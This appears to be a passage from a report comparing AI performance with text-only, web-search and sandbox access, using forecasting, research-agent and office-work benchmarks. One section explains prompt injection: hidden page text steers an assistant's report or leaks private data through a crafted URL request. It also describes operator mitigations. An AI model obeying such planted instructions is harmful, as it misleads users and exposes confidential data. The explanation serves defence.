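Some later results came from ordinary chat products. In November 2026 two papers refuted the hyperclique hypothesis, a conjecture about networks whose links each join three or more points. In the simplest case, the task is to find four points of which every three share a link. Exhaustive search checks every group of four, which takes time proportional to *n*⁴ for a network of *n* points, and the conjecture was that no method could be substantially faster. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (Alman, Li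 and colleagues, 2026) credits the main result to ChatGPT 6 Pro and links to the full chat. Fischer (2026) obtained the proof in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* in a long chat with another OpenAI model and had Claude refine it, with "only minimal human input" in both cases.

The central step in Fischer's paper rests on an identity that anyone who remembers school algebra can check:

*ab* + *cd* = *ad* + *cb* + (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *d*)

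Counting hypercliques means adding up a huge number of products. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm of a broad type could beat *n*⁴ if it combined the factors of every product in the same order. The new algorithm uses a matrix version of the identity to rearrange the sum into pieces, and evaluates each piece in whichever of two orders takes fewer steps. Dividing the problem in the obvious way gives *q*² smaller problems, where *q* is a fixed number. Rearranging them leaves only *q*(*q* + 1)/2, though each involves somewhat larger matrices. Repeating this many times lowers the exponent from 4 to 3.99999.

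ChatGPT can search the web and run code, so it may have used tools to produce a result in a chat window. But a reader can verify the proof from the page without knowing how the model found it, which isn't true of a sales forecast or a claim about a competitor's prices.

The tools used for one other mathematical result have been disclosed. Anthropic reports that an unreleased Claude model found a new lower bound connected with the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, during two sessions in Claude Code, which lets the model run commands and edit files. The model therefore had at least sandbox access. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas all failed. After Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Nobody has reported whether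 the same model would have succeeded with text alone.

### Where text alone breaks down

A text-only model has to rely on what it learned in training and what the user gives it. When it lacks a fact, it can either say so or guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed at, among those it didn't answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). In October 2026, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*).

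These rates measure how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each know 80 of the 100 facts a report needs. One that guesses on 59% of the rest will put about 12 false statements into the report, while one that guesses on 4% will put in about one and leave the other gaps visible. Someone can fill a visible gap with a few minutes of research, but a false statement that looks like all the others forces the reader to check the whole report. The harm from withholding search therefore depends heavily on the model, and a developer can reduce it by training the model to admit what it doesn't know.

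In a long exact calculation, the model may know the method perfectly and still make a slip. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never catches a mistake, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. This is consistent with the flat relationship between length and success in office tasks. Mertens and colleagues compared their results with earlier tests on research and software tasks, which mostly have definite right answers, and found that success there fell about four times as steeply with task length (measured in log-odds). One wrong digit in a loan schedule makes every later line wrong, while a long memo is still usable if one sentence is clumsy. Without tools, the model can still write the formula or a short program for a person to run, though this adds a hand-off.

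Proofs also contain long chains of steps, yet models now write proofs at the highest level. One reason may be that a mathematician can shorten a proof by replacing pages of calculation with an identity like the one above. A payroll for 3,000 employees has no such shortcut. A model can also reread its argument, find the gap and try something else.

The last kind of gap is information that exists but that nobody has given the model. A text-only model can draft a reply to an unhappy client, but the reply won't account for the discount the firm promised that client last spring unless somebody mentions it in the prompt. Users often leave such things out because they don't realise that the details matter.

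Vassilevska Williams and a student had tried the approach behind the 3SUM algorithm years earlier but hadn't found the identity needed to make it work, and the student's notes had sat untouched in her files since March 2023. After Claude's discovery, she gave the notes and two published papers to two publicly available Claude models and told them not to use the internet. Both refuted one set of conjectures within half an hour. After a second prompt, each found an algorithm fast enough to settle 3SUM and shortest paths. Without the notes, neither model managed even the first step in three attempts.

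This was a small and imperfect test. She ran each model only once with the notes, and she told the models not to use the internet but did not forbid running code. But the models and the instructions about the internet were the same both times, and the main difference was the file of notes, which only a few people had. The notes were unpublished, so a web search could not have found them, and a model would have needed access to her documents to get them without her help.

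## Read-only access: research and forecasting

Read-only access covers web search and also lookups in private files, such as the ones that held Vassilevska Williams's notes.

Search gives a model facts newer than its training, such as this month's price of teak. It also lets the model attach a source to each claim, so a reader can check the claim without repeating the research. Finally, search lets a model use collections too large to paste into a chat. For example, it can search 10,000 supplier contracts for price caps and open the dozen that contain one.

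### How a research assistant works

Several AI companies sell research assistants, often under the name "deep research". These agents take a question, search for several minutes or longer, and return a report with citations. Suppose the garden furniture maker wants to know why its competitors' teak benches have become cheaper.

| Step | What the assistant does | Access the step needs |
|---|---|---|
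| Plan | Splits the question into bench prices, timber costs and import duties | Text-only |
| Search | Sends queries and chooses pages from the results | Read-only |
| Read | Opens the pages and takes out the relevant figures | Read-only, plus a login for paid databases |
| Compare | Looks for conflicts and gaps between sources | Text-only for a few figures, sandbox for large tables |
| Write | Drafts the report and links each claim to a page | Text-only |
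| Check | Reopens the cited pages to confirm that they support the claims | Read-only |

The assistant usually repeats the middle steps many times. If it reads that an import duty fell in March, it can search for the duty and then for prices before and after the change. With read-only access, it can't ask a supplier whether anybody actually pays the list price, because sending an email requires gated access or a person. Many commercial research assistants can also run code, so their test scores may partly reflect sandbox access.

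A mistake made early in this process can reach the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines three open-source systems in which several agents divide the work. On 20 research tasks, it samples up to ten sentences from each agent, discards those that need no citation, and looks for the agent that introduced each error. Knowing the source helps with repairs, because the agent that writes the final report may be repeating what another agent got wrong while summarising a page.

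### How accurate the reports are

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tests for these systems. In "deep search" tests, the agent has to find a fact, and a program compares its answer with the right one. In "deep research" tests, it has to write a long report, which is closer to what a consultant sells but much harder to grade because there is no single right answer.

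DeepResearch Bench, a common test for academic questions, consists of 100 PhD-level research tasks. It grades each report on coverage, analysis and how well it follows instructions, and separately checks whether each cited page supports the claim attached to it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that in the 2025 results, the share of citations that passed this check ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

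These percentages favour cautious systems. A report that gets 19 of 20 citations right scores higher than one that gets 78 of 100 right, though the second contains four times as many supported claims. The percentages are also a poor guide to how long the reader will spend checking. At 78%, a report with 50 citations has about 11 bad ones, and at 94% it has three. The reader doesn't know which they are, so finding them all means checking all 50 in both cases. At two minutes each, that takes 100 minutes, close to the 109 that experts needed to review an average GDPval deliverable. Higher accuracy saves checking time only once it is high enough that the reader can safely check a sample.

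DRACO, a 2026 test, is built from 100 tasks that people had given to the AI search company Perplexity, across ten fields including law and medicine. The best system scored lowest on factual accuracy (68%) and citation quality (65%). Both are rubric scores, and a report can lose points by omitting a fact that the graders expected, so 68% doesn't mean that 32% of the statements were false. The rubrics for medicine and law contained the most penalties, which fits a finding in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* that high-stakes fields are the most vulnerable to bad references.

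That paper is mainly about a cruder failure, citing a page that doesn't exist, which most tests of research assistants don't look for. A program can catch a dead link in a second by trying to open it, but someone has to read a real page to discover that it doesn't support the claim. AI can do some of this reading. *DeepFact* (2026) describes an agent that checks claims in reports on research questions over several steps. It was 14.3 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary research agent given the same job, and 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE, an older fact-checking system. The test publishes a reason with every verdict and lets others challenge it, because the answer key may be wrong.

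Experts have mostly graded these reports and seldom written their own for comparison. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten people with PhD-level training rated 72 reports without knowing which agent wrote which. The reports covered 12 questions, with six different agents answering each one. Three of the raters read each report and scored its breadth, depth and overall quality from 1 to 10. This design can show which agent is best, but not whether a human researcher given the same amount of time would have done better.

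Read-only access causes few of these errors, however common they are. An agent that misreads a journal article would misread it just as badly if it could also make payments from the company's bank account.

### How forecasting bots work

Forecasts can be judged more reliably than research, because the event either happens or it doesn't. The output is a probability, which people can use without copying code or filling in forms. Forecasting is therefore the clearest case of work for which read-only access might be enough.

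Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a bot they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It works in three stages:

1. Ten agents research the question separately. Each one chooses its own searches, reads the results, searches again if necessary and settles on a probability.
2. A supervisor agent reads all ten lines of reasoning and looks for disagreements, for example about how often similar events have happened before. It runs more searches to resolve them. If it is highly confident in its correction, its own forecast replaces the average of the ten.
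3. A formula pushes the result away from 50%, because language models hedge too much.

The formula multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3, so a forecast of 70% becomes about 81% and a forecast of 30% becomes about 19%. This step needs no access, and the other two need only search.

Alur and colleagues measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test, the bot scored 0.1076. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, scored 0.1110, but the difference was not statistically significant.

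The bot was forecasting events whose outcomes were already known, so a search could reveal the answer. A query about Alphabet's share price in July, for example, might return an article from December. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked information of this kind, and that removing the suspicious ones barely changed the score. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's AI forecasting research, still treats tests on past events as weak evidence that a bot equals the best humans.

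### Forecasting without search

Alur and colleagues also ran their bot with search switched off, which comes close to isolating the effect of access, as most studies do not. In August 2025 they tested both versions on live prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. The outcomes were not yet known, so they could not leak to the bot. The table compares these results with their tests on ForecastBench.

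| Questions | Brier score without search | Brier score with search | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 498 questions | 0.123 | 0.114 | 7% |
| ForecastBench, the 76 taken from prediction markets | 0.116 | 0.085 | 27% |
| Live markets that closed within days, 64 questions | 0.361 | 0.100 | 72% |

In the live test, the version without search did worse than a person who answers 50% to everything. It scored the same as a forecaster who gives the true outcome a 40% chance every time. The training data for OpenAI's o3, a leading model of the time, ended in May 2024, which would leave more than a year of news missing. A model missing that much news can be confidently wrong about who holds an office or whether a bill has already passed.

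The 72% probably overstates how much search matters for forecasting in general, because the previous week's news has often nearly settled markets that close within days. For 1,750 markets that were still open, the researchers compared the bot's forecasts with the market price instead. The typical gap was about 23 percentage points with search and 30 without, so search made much less difference there.

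A person can also supply the missing news. On the 76 market questions, adding only the market price to the prompt improved the no-search version's score from 0.116 to 0.103, about 42% of the improvement from search. The price is one number that a person can paste in seconds, and it sums up the research of everyone who traded. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces ForecastBench's leaderboard for April 2026, which scores forecasters on an index where higher is better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.8 with the crowd's forecast in its prompt but no search or tools. Cassi, the best bot with search, scored 67.9, and superforecasters scored 70.9.

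Text-only access may lose almost nothing on questions that a crowd has already studied. But a company that wants to know whether its own supplier will deliver by June has no market price to paste into the prompt. Giving a forecaster the market price can also hide how little the forecaster adds. According to *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it.

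How the bot searches also matters. In the ForecastBench experiments, a weak search service with three queries fixed in advance improved the score only from 0.1230 to 0.1217. A better service, with an agent free to follow up on what it found, improved it to 0.1140. Earlier researchers concluded that search doesn't help forecasting, which Alur and colleagues attribute partly to overly simple search tools. In this case, more autonomy at the same level of access made search more useful.

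### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events, runs tournaments between bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. The questions are about things like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots can't see the professionals' answers, and nobody can look up the outcomes. For each team, Metaculus combines the members' forecasts into one, using the median for yes/no questions. It then compares the two teams with a head-to-head score:

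score = 100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened ÷ probability the professionals gave to it)

The formula applies to yes/no questions, and other question types use a similar rule. A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table shows what each average would mean if the professionals had given the true outcome an 80% chance.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' forecast if the professionals said 80% |
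|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026 is far smaller than the gap chance alone could produce, as Wilson (2026) acknowledges in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A test with about a hundred shared questions can't prove that two teams are equal, but it can rule out a large gap. In spring, Metaculus put the 95% confidence interval for the difference between −4.87 and 2.37. Even at −4.87, the bots would have assigned a probability of 76% where the professionals assigned 80%.

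Individual bots are weaker than this suggests. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four still did. Pooling bots indiscriminately doesn't help either. In summer, a team of the ten best bots lost by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 lost by about 12.

The bots caught up without wider access to the world. Bots in 2024 could already search the news, and those in 2026 used better models and searched more thoroughly. Metaculus enters its own bots, which use the simplest design. A news service finds relevant articles, and the software pastes a summary into a fixed prompt. The model has no tools. Following the prompt, it writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome might come about, then gives a probability. One of these simple bots won the tournament in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026.

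The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research services in parallel and took screenshots of the web pages that would be used to resolve each question. This description comes from its developer, and Metaculus doesn't treat these methods as the reason the bot won. *AI forecasting in 2026* finds that, among 39 bots surveyed in autumn 2025, those with more research sources tended to score higher. Winners averaged 1.75 sources and the others averaged one. Builders who add sources may also be more careful in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show how much the extra sources helped.

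Not all tournament bots stay strictly within read-only access. Some operate a web browser, others may run code, and every bot submits its forecasts to Metaculus automatically. But a person could type in each probability in a few seconds, so removing automatic submission would add almost no work.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to people and machines, with about 50 questions a season. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. In September an AI won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). With so few questions, luck matters a great deal. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by De Neufville, a professional forecaster who works with Preseen, compares Cup placings to exhibition results. The comparison with the professional team is better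 evidence, and in it the professionals were still ahead, but not by a statistically significant margin.

There is a similar dispute over ForecastBench. In July 2026 its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disagrees, and reports that language models haven't equalled its forecasters in its client work, though the sample is small. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but it has a point about the age of the human forecasts. The superforecasters' forecasts date from 2024, whereas Metaculus's professionals forecast new questions every season.

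### What a forecast is worth

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Computing for the better bots in the autumn 2025 survey cost about $1.40 per question. De Neufville estimates that a model can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government PDFs, and for another it followed the Pope's travels through Vatican newsletters. A human forecaster would usually skip this work and rely on judgement.

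A bot can be useful even when it is less accurate than the market. On a harder set of 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, Bridgewater's bot scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average that put about a third of the weight on the bot scored 0.106. An investment firm could use that improvement without letting the AI place trades, as long as there is time for a person to read the forecast before trading.

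Most decisions need more than one probability, though. A furniture maker deciding whether to raise prices wants to know how sales would change with the increase and without it. Alexander lists conditional questions like these among those AI forecasters have yet to show they can answer well. The answers are also hard to score, because the firm will take only one of the two options.

### Hurricanes

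Weather forecasting shows how valuable an AI system with an even narrower interface can be. Google DeepMind's hurricane model takes in weather data and predicts a storm's path and strength. It doesn't choose its own sources or write reports. In June 2025 DeepMind announced a partnership with the US National Hurricane Center. DeepMind reported that the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were about as accurate as the 3.5-day forecasts of the European ensemble, a leading conventional system that runs many simulations of the same weather. That could give coastal towns an extra day and a half to prepare.

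The center's meteorologists still issue the official forecast, and they consult the model alongside conventional ones. The model predicted storms' paths well in the 2025 season.

The model can't order an evacuation, but nobody considers it uncompetitive for that reason. One meteorologist can read its output and pass the result to millions of people, so the hand-off takes almost no work per person reached. Because this is a specialised model rather than a language model with its tools removed, the example doesn't show how much a general system loses under restriction. It does count against the broadest claim, that an AI that can't act has no practical value.

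### What search can't find

Much of what a researcher needs is behind a login. Legal databases, market data and many journals charge for access, and a company's own records are closed to outsiders. An AI usually needs a read-only account to reach these sources, and a better search engine doesn't help. De Neufville reports that forecasting agents also can't read some public pages that people can, especially those that use JavaScript code to load their contents.

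Some information doesn't exist until someone produces it. If no page records why a furniture shop's largest customer left last month, an assistant that can only read will either report the gap or guess, and a person has to call the customer and ask. Similarly, an assistant can collect every published measurement of a compound, but if nobody has tested it at the temperature in question, someone has to run the experiment. Research assistants are therefore most useful where the facts are already written down but scattered. Where most of the budget goes on interviews or experiments, faster reading saves only a small part of it.

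### Hostile pages and revealing queries

An assistant that reads the web is exposed to prompt injection. A seller can write an instruction on a product page, in white letters that human visitors don't see, telling any AI to rank the product first. With read-only access, a successful attack can't delete files or make a payment, but it can distort the assistant's report, and an employee who trusts the report may then make the payment.

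It can also steal information, because opening a web page sends a request to that page's server. Suppose the consultancy's assistant has the furniture maker's cost figures in its files when it opens a competitor's page. Hidden text on the page contains an instruction to add the cost figures to another web address and open it. To the assistant, this is just reading another page, but the attacker owns the server at that address and finds the figures in its log of visits.

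The attack needs private information, hostile text and a route to the attacker's server, so an operator can stop it by removing any one of them. Codex's default search removes the route by using pages OpenAI has already collected, so the assistant's request never reaches a server the attacker controls. Those pages may still contain hostile instructions. An operator can also give one agent the private files and another the open web, and have a person decide what passes between them. This adds a hand-off, but only for research that needs both.

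Search queries can reveal secrets even without an attack. A law firm that searches for two companies' names together with "merger approval" reveals to the search provider that its client may be involved in a merger. An inventor who searches for earlier patents may describe the invention in the query before filing for a patent. Human researchers leak information in the same way, but an agent may send dozens of queries for one question and copy details from a confidential brief into each. An operator can filter the queries or have someone approve them.

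Searching a copy on the firm's own computers avoids the problem, but the copy lacks anything that has appeared since its last update. A law firm searching decades of court judgments loses very little this way, but a forecasting bot using a month-old copy of the news would lose much of the benefit of searching.

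## A closed sandbox: files, calculations and office documents

Suppose the furniture maker gives its consultant a file of 40,000 past orders and asks for a sales forecast. A text-only model can explain how to make one, and a model with search can find timber prices for the forecast, but neither can reliably add up 40,000 orders. A sandbox gives the model a computer to do the calculations. If the sandbox is completely closed, the model can't search the web, so the files it receives must contain everything it needs.

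### How a sandbox works

A sandbox is usually a container, a walled-off part of a larger machine that behaves like a small computer of its own. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, describe a very simple one. It runs Linux with the programming language Python and a few scientific libraries. The model can run commands, view and edit files, and declare the task finished. With a sandbox like this, the forecast might go as follows:

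1. The consultant puts the order file in a folder and writes a request.
2. The model writes a short program to total the sales for each month, and the scaffold runs it in the container.
3. The program fails because some of the dates are in the American format, and the scaffold returns the error message.
4. The model corrects the program, runs it again and gets the monthly totals.
5. The model calculates a forecast, tests the method on last year's sales, and builds a spreadsheet with a chart.
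6. The scaffold copies the spreadsheet out of the container for the consultant.

The model sees the error message, so it can fix its own mistakes. It can't do this when it writes a program in a chat window and never learns what happened. In one test by Cheng and colleagues, a model had to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. An early attempt produced sentences of 90, 95 and 91 characters, two of which contained "the". The model then wrote a program to try combinations of phrases and found 363 that met the conditions. With text-only access, a person would have had to count the characters and report back.

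Sandboxes need few computing resources. Each container used about 200 megabytes of memory at its peak, and running the commands took less than 4% of the total time. The model spent most of the time reading and writing text.

### Calculations too long to write out

A model can read and write only a limited number of tokens on one task. Lin and Xu (2025) prove in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that this limit prevents a model from completing some calculations without running code, even if it has the correct method.

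Suppose a model has to check each of 10 million numbers. With code, it can write a loop a few dozen tokens long, and the loop would be the same length for 100 million numbers. Without code, it has to write out every check, which at ten tokens each takes 100 million tokens, far more than fits in an ordinary chat. Even if the limit is raised, a larger problem will exceed it, while the program for that problem will still fit. According to the theorem, a model with code can carry out every method that it could in text alone, and for large enough problems it can also carry out methods that it couldn't in text.

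Lin and Xu also prove a version that doesn't depend on length. Suppose the answer is the output of a function that behaves randomly, as cryptographic hash functions are designed to. A model that can't run the function can only guess. For a 20-bit output, each guess has about a one in a million chance of being right.

The theorem compares ways of carrying out the same method, but a text-only model may be able to use a better method. For example, it can add the numbers from 1 to 10 million without a loop by calculating 10,000,000 × 10,000,001 ÷ 2. There is no such formula for the furniture maker's orders. The program saves tokens only if the data is in a file, because a table pasted into the prompt uses the same number of tokens with or without code.

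A person can run the program for a text-only model, but may have to relay commands and results more than once. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the stronger models took about 13 turns per task, and most turns were a command and its result. At two minutes per turn, a person would need nearly half an hour to relay them.

Lin and Xu tested whether access to Python helped a small open model, Qwen3-8B, solve 512 very hard competition problems in mathematics. The model had 256 attempts at each problem with Python and 256 without it. Of the 512 problems, 15.4% were solved only by the version with Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only version. Python's advantage was largest on problems that suit a standard algorithm, but it was still about nine percentage points on the most abstract ones. In one case, the model guessed from a simple example that the answer was √3, tested the guess numerically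 on other examples, and then looked for a proof.

These figures overstate what a user would notice. A problem counts as solved if any of the 256 attempts is right, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt is right. The version with Python also had extra training that the text-only version apparently didn't have, so some of the gain may come from the training.

### The same models with and without a computer

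Cheng and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of sandbox access. They gave seven models the same questions, first in plain text and then with a sandbox, and did no extra training for this comparison. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed, with Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, shown separately from the other six.

| Field | Average change, six stronger models | Range across those six | Change for Qwen3-4B |
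|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +8.2 | +4.2 to +15.5 | −13.5 |
| Following exact instructions | +5.3 | −11.7 to +14.4 | −4.7 |
| Physics | +5.1 | +1.7 to +7.6 | +2.7 |
| Chemistry | +4.3 | +0.5 to +14.4 | −7.1 |
| Questions on long documents | +2.0 | −0.7 to +6.2 | +1.9 |
| Biomedicine | −0.4 | −6.8 to +3.8 | −0.8 |

The gains are largest where a program can calculate or check the answer. In mathematics, GPT-5's score rose from 87.8% to 97.9%, eliminating more than four-fifths of its errors. In biomedicine, where the questions are multiple choice and mostly test medical knowledge, having a computer didn't help on average. GPT-5 lost 6.8 points there, and MiniMax-M2, another strong model, lost 11.7 on following instructions, although Cheng and colleagues describe the benefits for strong models as consistent across all fields. Changes of a point or two could easily be due to chance, since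 most of the tests had only a few hundred questions.

With long documents, the main benefit of a sandbox was that models used fewer tokens. The documents for each question came to around 100,000 tokens, and a text-only model had to read all of them. A model with a sandbox could search the files for a keyword and open only the relevant lines. This cut token use by 72% to 87% for the four models whose use the researchers measured. On most other tasks, models used more tokens with a sandbox because they tried things out before answering.

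This sandbox had internet access, so it was not closed. The models used the connection to install software and fetch information. In one chemistry task, a model had to predict the properties of compounds from their names, so it downloaded a program that converts names into molecular structures. Cheng and colleagues reworded the questions to stop models from looking up the answers, and checked a sample of the runs by hand. But they did not run the test offline, so nobody knows how much of each gain would remain.

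Most of the mathematics gain would probably remain in a closed sandbox, because 43% of the stronger models' turns in that field involved computation, which needs no network connection. The chemistry gain is less certain, since 18% of the turns involved outside resources. An operator could install the most useful chemistry programs in advance, but would have to guess which ones the model will need.

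The smallest model did worse with a computer because it used the computer badly. It took nearly twice as many turns as the other models, but fewer than 3% of its turns did any calculation, and a similar share read or wrote files. Cheng and colleagues then trained it in the sandbox on general reading tasks. Its mathematics score with the sandbox rose from 32.5% to 53.3%, so its earlier loss was due to a lack of ability. Its text-only score also rose, from 46.0% to 51.0%. A developer can therefore train a model with more access than customers will give it, and the model will keep some of the benefit without the computer.

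### Tools that add nothing

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about tools. They studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two small agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or measure them. They compared each agent with the same agent told not to write code, and with a separate model trained on similar data but without tools. At least one of these tool-free models solved 93% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96% of those that Thyme did.

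Many of the tool calls were pointless. When asked what a glove in a street-food photo was made of, one agent wrote code that only displayed the original photo again. A model with no tools answered correctly on its first try. On questions where DeepEyesV2 used a tool, having tools corrected a wrong answer 9.3% of the time and made a right answer wrong 9.4% of the time, compared with the same agent without tools.

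The researchers also let the agents write code but replaced every result with a blank. On one chart-reading test, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with its tools, 87.1% with blank results, and 83.3% when told not to write code. So it seems to have gained more from writing code, which a text-only model can also do, than from running it.

A high overlap is compatible with a large gain, so the 93% doesn't contradict the gains that Cheng and colleagues found. GPT-5 solved 87.8% of the mathematics problems without a computer and 97.9% with one. If it solved all the same problems with the computer plus some new ones, then 90% of the problems it solved with the computer were ones it had also solved without it. The better evidence against the image agents' tools is that they barely improved overall scores and introduced about as many errors as they fixed.

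The studies also used tools for different kinds of work. A program that adds up 40,000 orders gives the model a number it didn't have. Code that crops a photo usually shows the model part of a picture it has already seen, although a crop can help with small details. The model's ability matters too, since the smallest model in the study by Cheng and colleagues also failed to benefit from tools until it was trained to use them.

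Guo and colleagues caution that their results describe two agents and four kinds of task. The results are a good reason not to treat tool calls as evidence that tools are useful, but they don't show that today's leading models use tools without benefit. Cheng and colleagues tested much stronger models, but these date from 2025, and most of the questions resemble exam questions with one right answer. Neither study covers tasks like writing a market report or preparing a client presentation.

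### Office work in a sandbox

Two benchmarks, *GDPval* and APEX-Agents, come closer to what office workers are paid to do. *GDPval* covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the 1,320 tasks on their own work. APEX-Agents covers only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, compares the two.

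| | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 |
| Average time for an expert | About 7 hours | About 2 hours |
| Web access | Yes | No |
| Files supplied | Only those needed | Many irrelevant ones as well |
| Usual output | Office documents | Text, in about 90% of tasks |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | AI checks answers against a rubric |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% |

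GDPval's graders compare a human's deliverable with a model's without being told which is which. They preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of cases and called it a tie in 14%, which gives the model its 74%. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of cases. Models in both rounds could search the web and create files, so most of the improvement probably came from better models rather than wider access. Grading is partly subjective, since human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

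Models have improved considerably since February 2026, so both scores in the table are probably out of date. Models also now take fewer turns to do a task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

The sandbox matters partly because it lets a model produce files. PDFs, spreadsheets and miscellaneous file types make up more than 80% of GDPval's deliverables, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). A text-only model can supply the words and figures, but a person then has to build the file. Claude Opus 4.1 beat the human expert on 45% of spreadsheet tasks but only 14% of plain-text tasks. The Decoder suggests that neat formatting impresses graders. The two kinds of task also tend to come from different occupations.

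A sandbox also lets the model inspect the files it has made. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs originally contained stray black squares, which a model can't detect if it never opens the file. OpenAI's researchers wrote a prompt telling the model to turn its documents into images and check them. It then did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and the black squares disappeared. Serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. The researchers had also improved the scaffold in other ways, so the inspections may not account for all of these improvements.

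Brand and Burnham report that over half of GDPval's tasks involve research and rely on the live web, so GDPval is not a test of a closed sandbox. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards, which the model is supposed to find online. In a closed sandbox, somebody would have to download the standards first. That might take ten minutes of a seven-hour job, but only if the person knows in advance which documents the model will need. Other tasks come with everything required, such as writing an insurance report from two investigators' notes and some images.

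APEX-Agents is closer to a closed sandbox. In one task, the model has to work out what shareholders would receive if a company became a real estate investment trust, using a spreadsheet and documents stored among files about unrelated companies. In another, it has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The answer to the legal question may be a few paragraphs, which a text-only model could write if someone gave it the right documents, but in the sandbox the model can search for them itself.

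The gap between 74% and 30% doesn't measure the value of web access. APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them harder for AI, and the messy folders add to the difficulty. The grading standards also differ, since one is a rubric that requires particular facts and the other is a comparison with a human's work.

Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents also understates what models can do, because it gives them 79 tools to choose from and manage. Many of these only repackage standard Python functions that models can already use, so they complicate the interface without letting the model do anything new. A simpler sandbox for running code might well produce higher scores.

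Models also differ in how well they use the same tools. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 models the same 27 tools and 191 tasks. A typical task is to check an expense claim against a spreadsheet, a photo of a receipt and the company's rules. On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both got the right answer, but the first took three steps and the second took 15, only two of which produced new evidence. Judging sandboxes by the slower model would therefore understate their usefulness. The researchers chose tools that were sufficient for every task, so the benchmark can't measure how often office work needs more than these tools provide.

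### What the office tests leave out

In all these tests, the model receives one set of instructions and returns one result. A real account manager would ask the client when the equipment has to arrive, get a discount approved and revise the quote after a phone call. Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks also come without the company's policies or strategy, and their creators removed confidential data. *GDPval* excludes work that depends on proprietary software, communication with other people or knowledge that nobody has written down. In a separate *GDPval* experiment, the models did worse when the prompts gave less context.

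Much of the excluded work would need at least gated access, or a person to pass messages and enter data. So the scores measure how well AI does office work that can be done on an isolated computer, not how much of an office worker's week that work takes up. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people spend less time producing documents and more time assigning and checking work. That change could be worth a great deal even if no job disappears.

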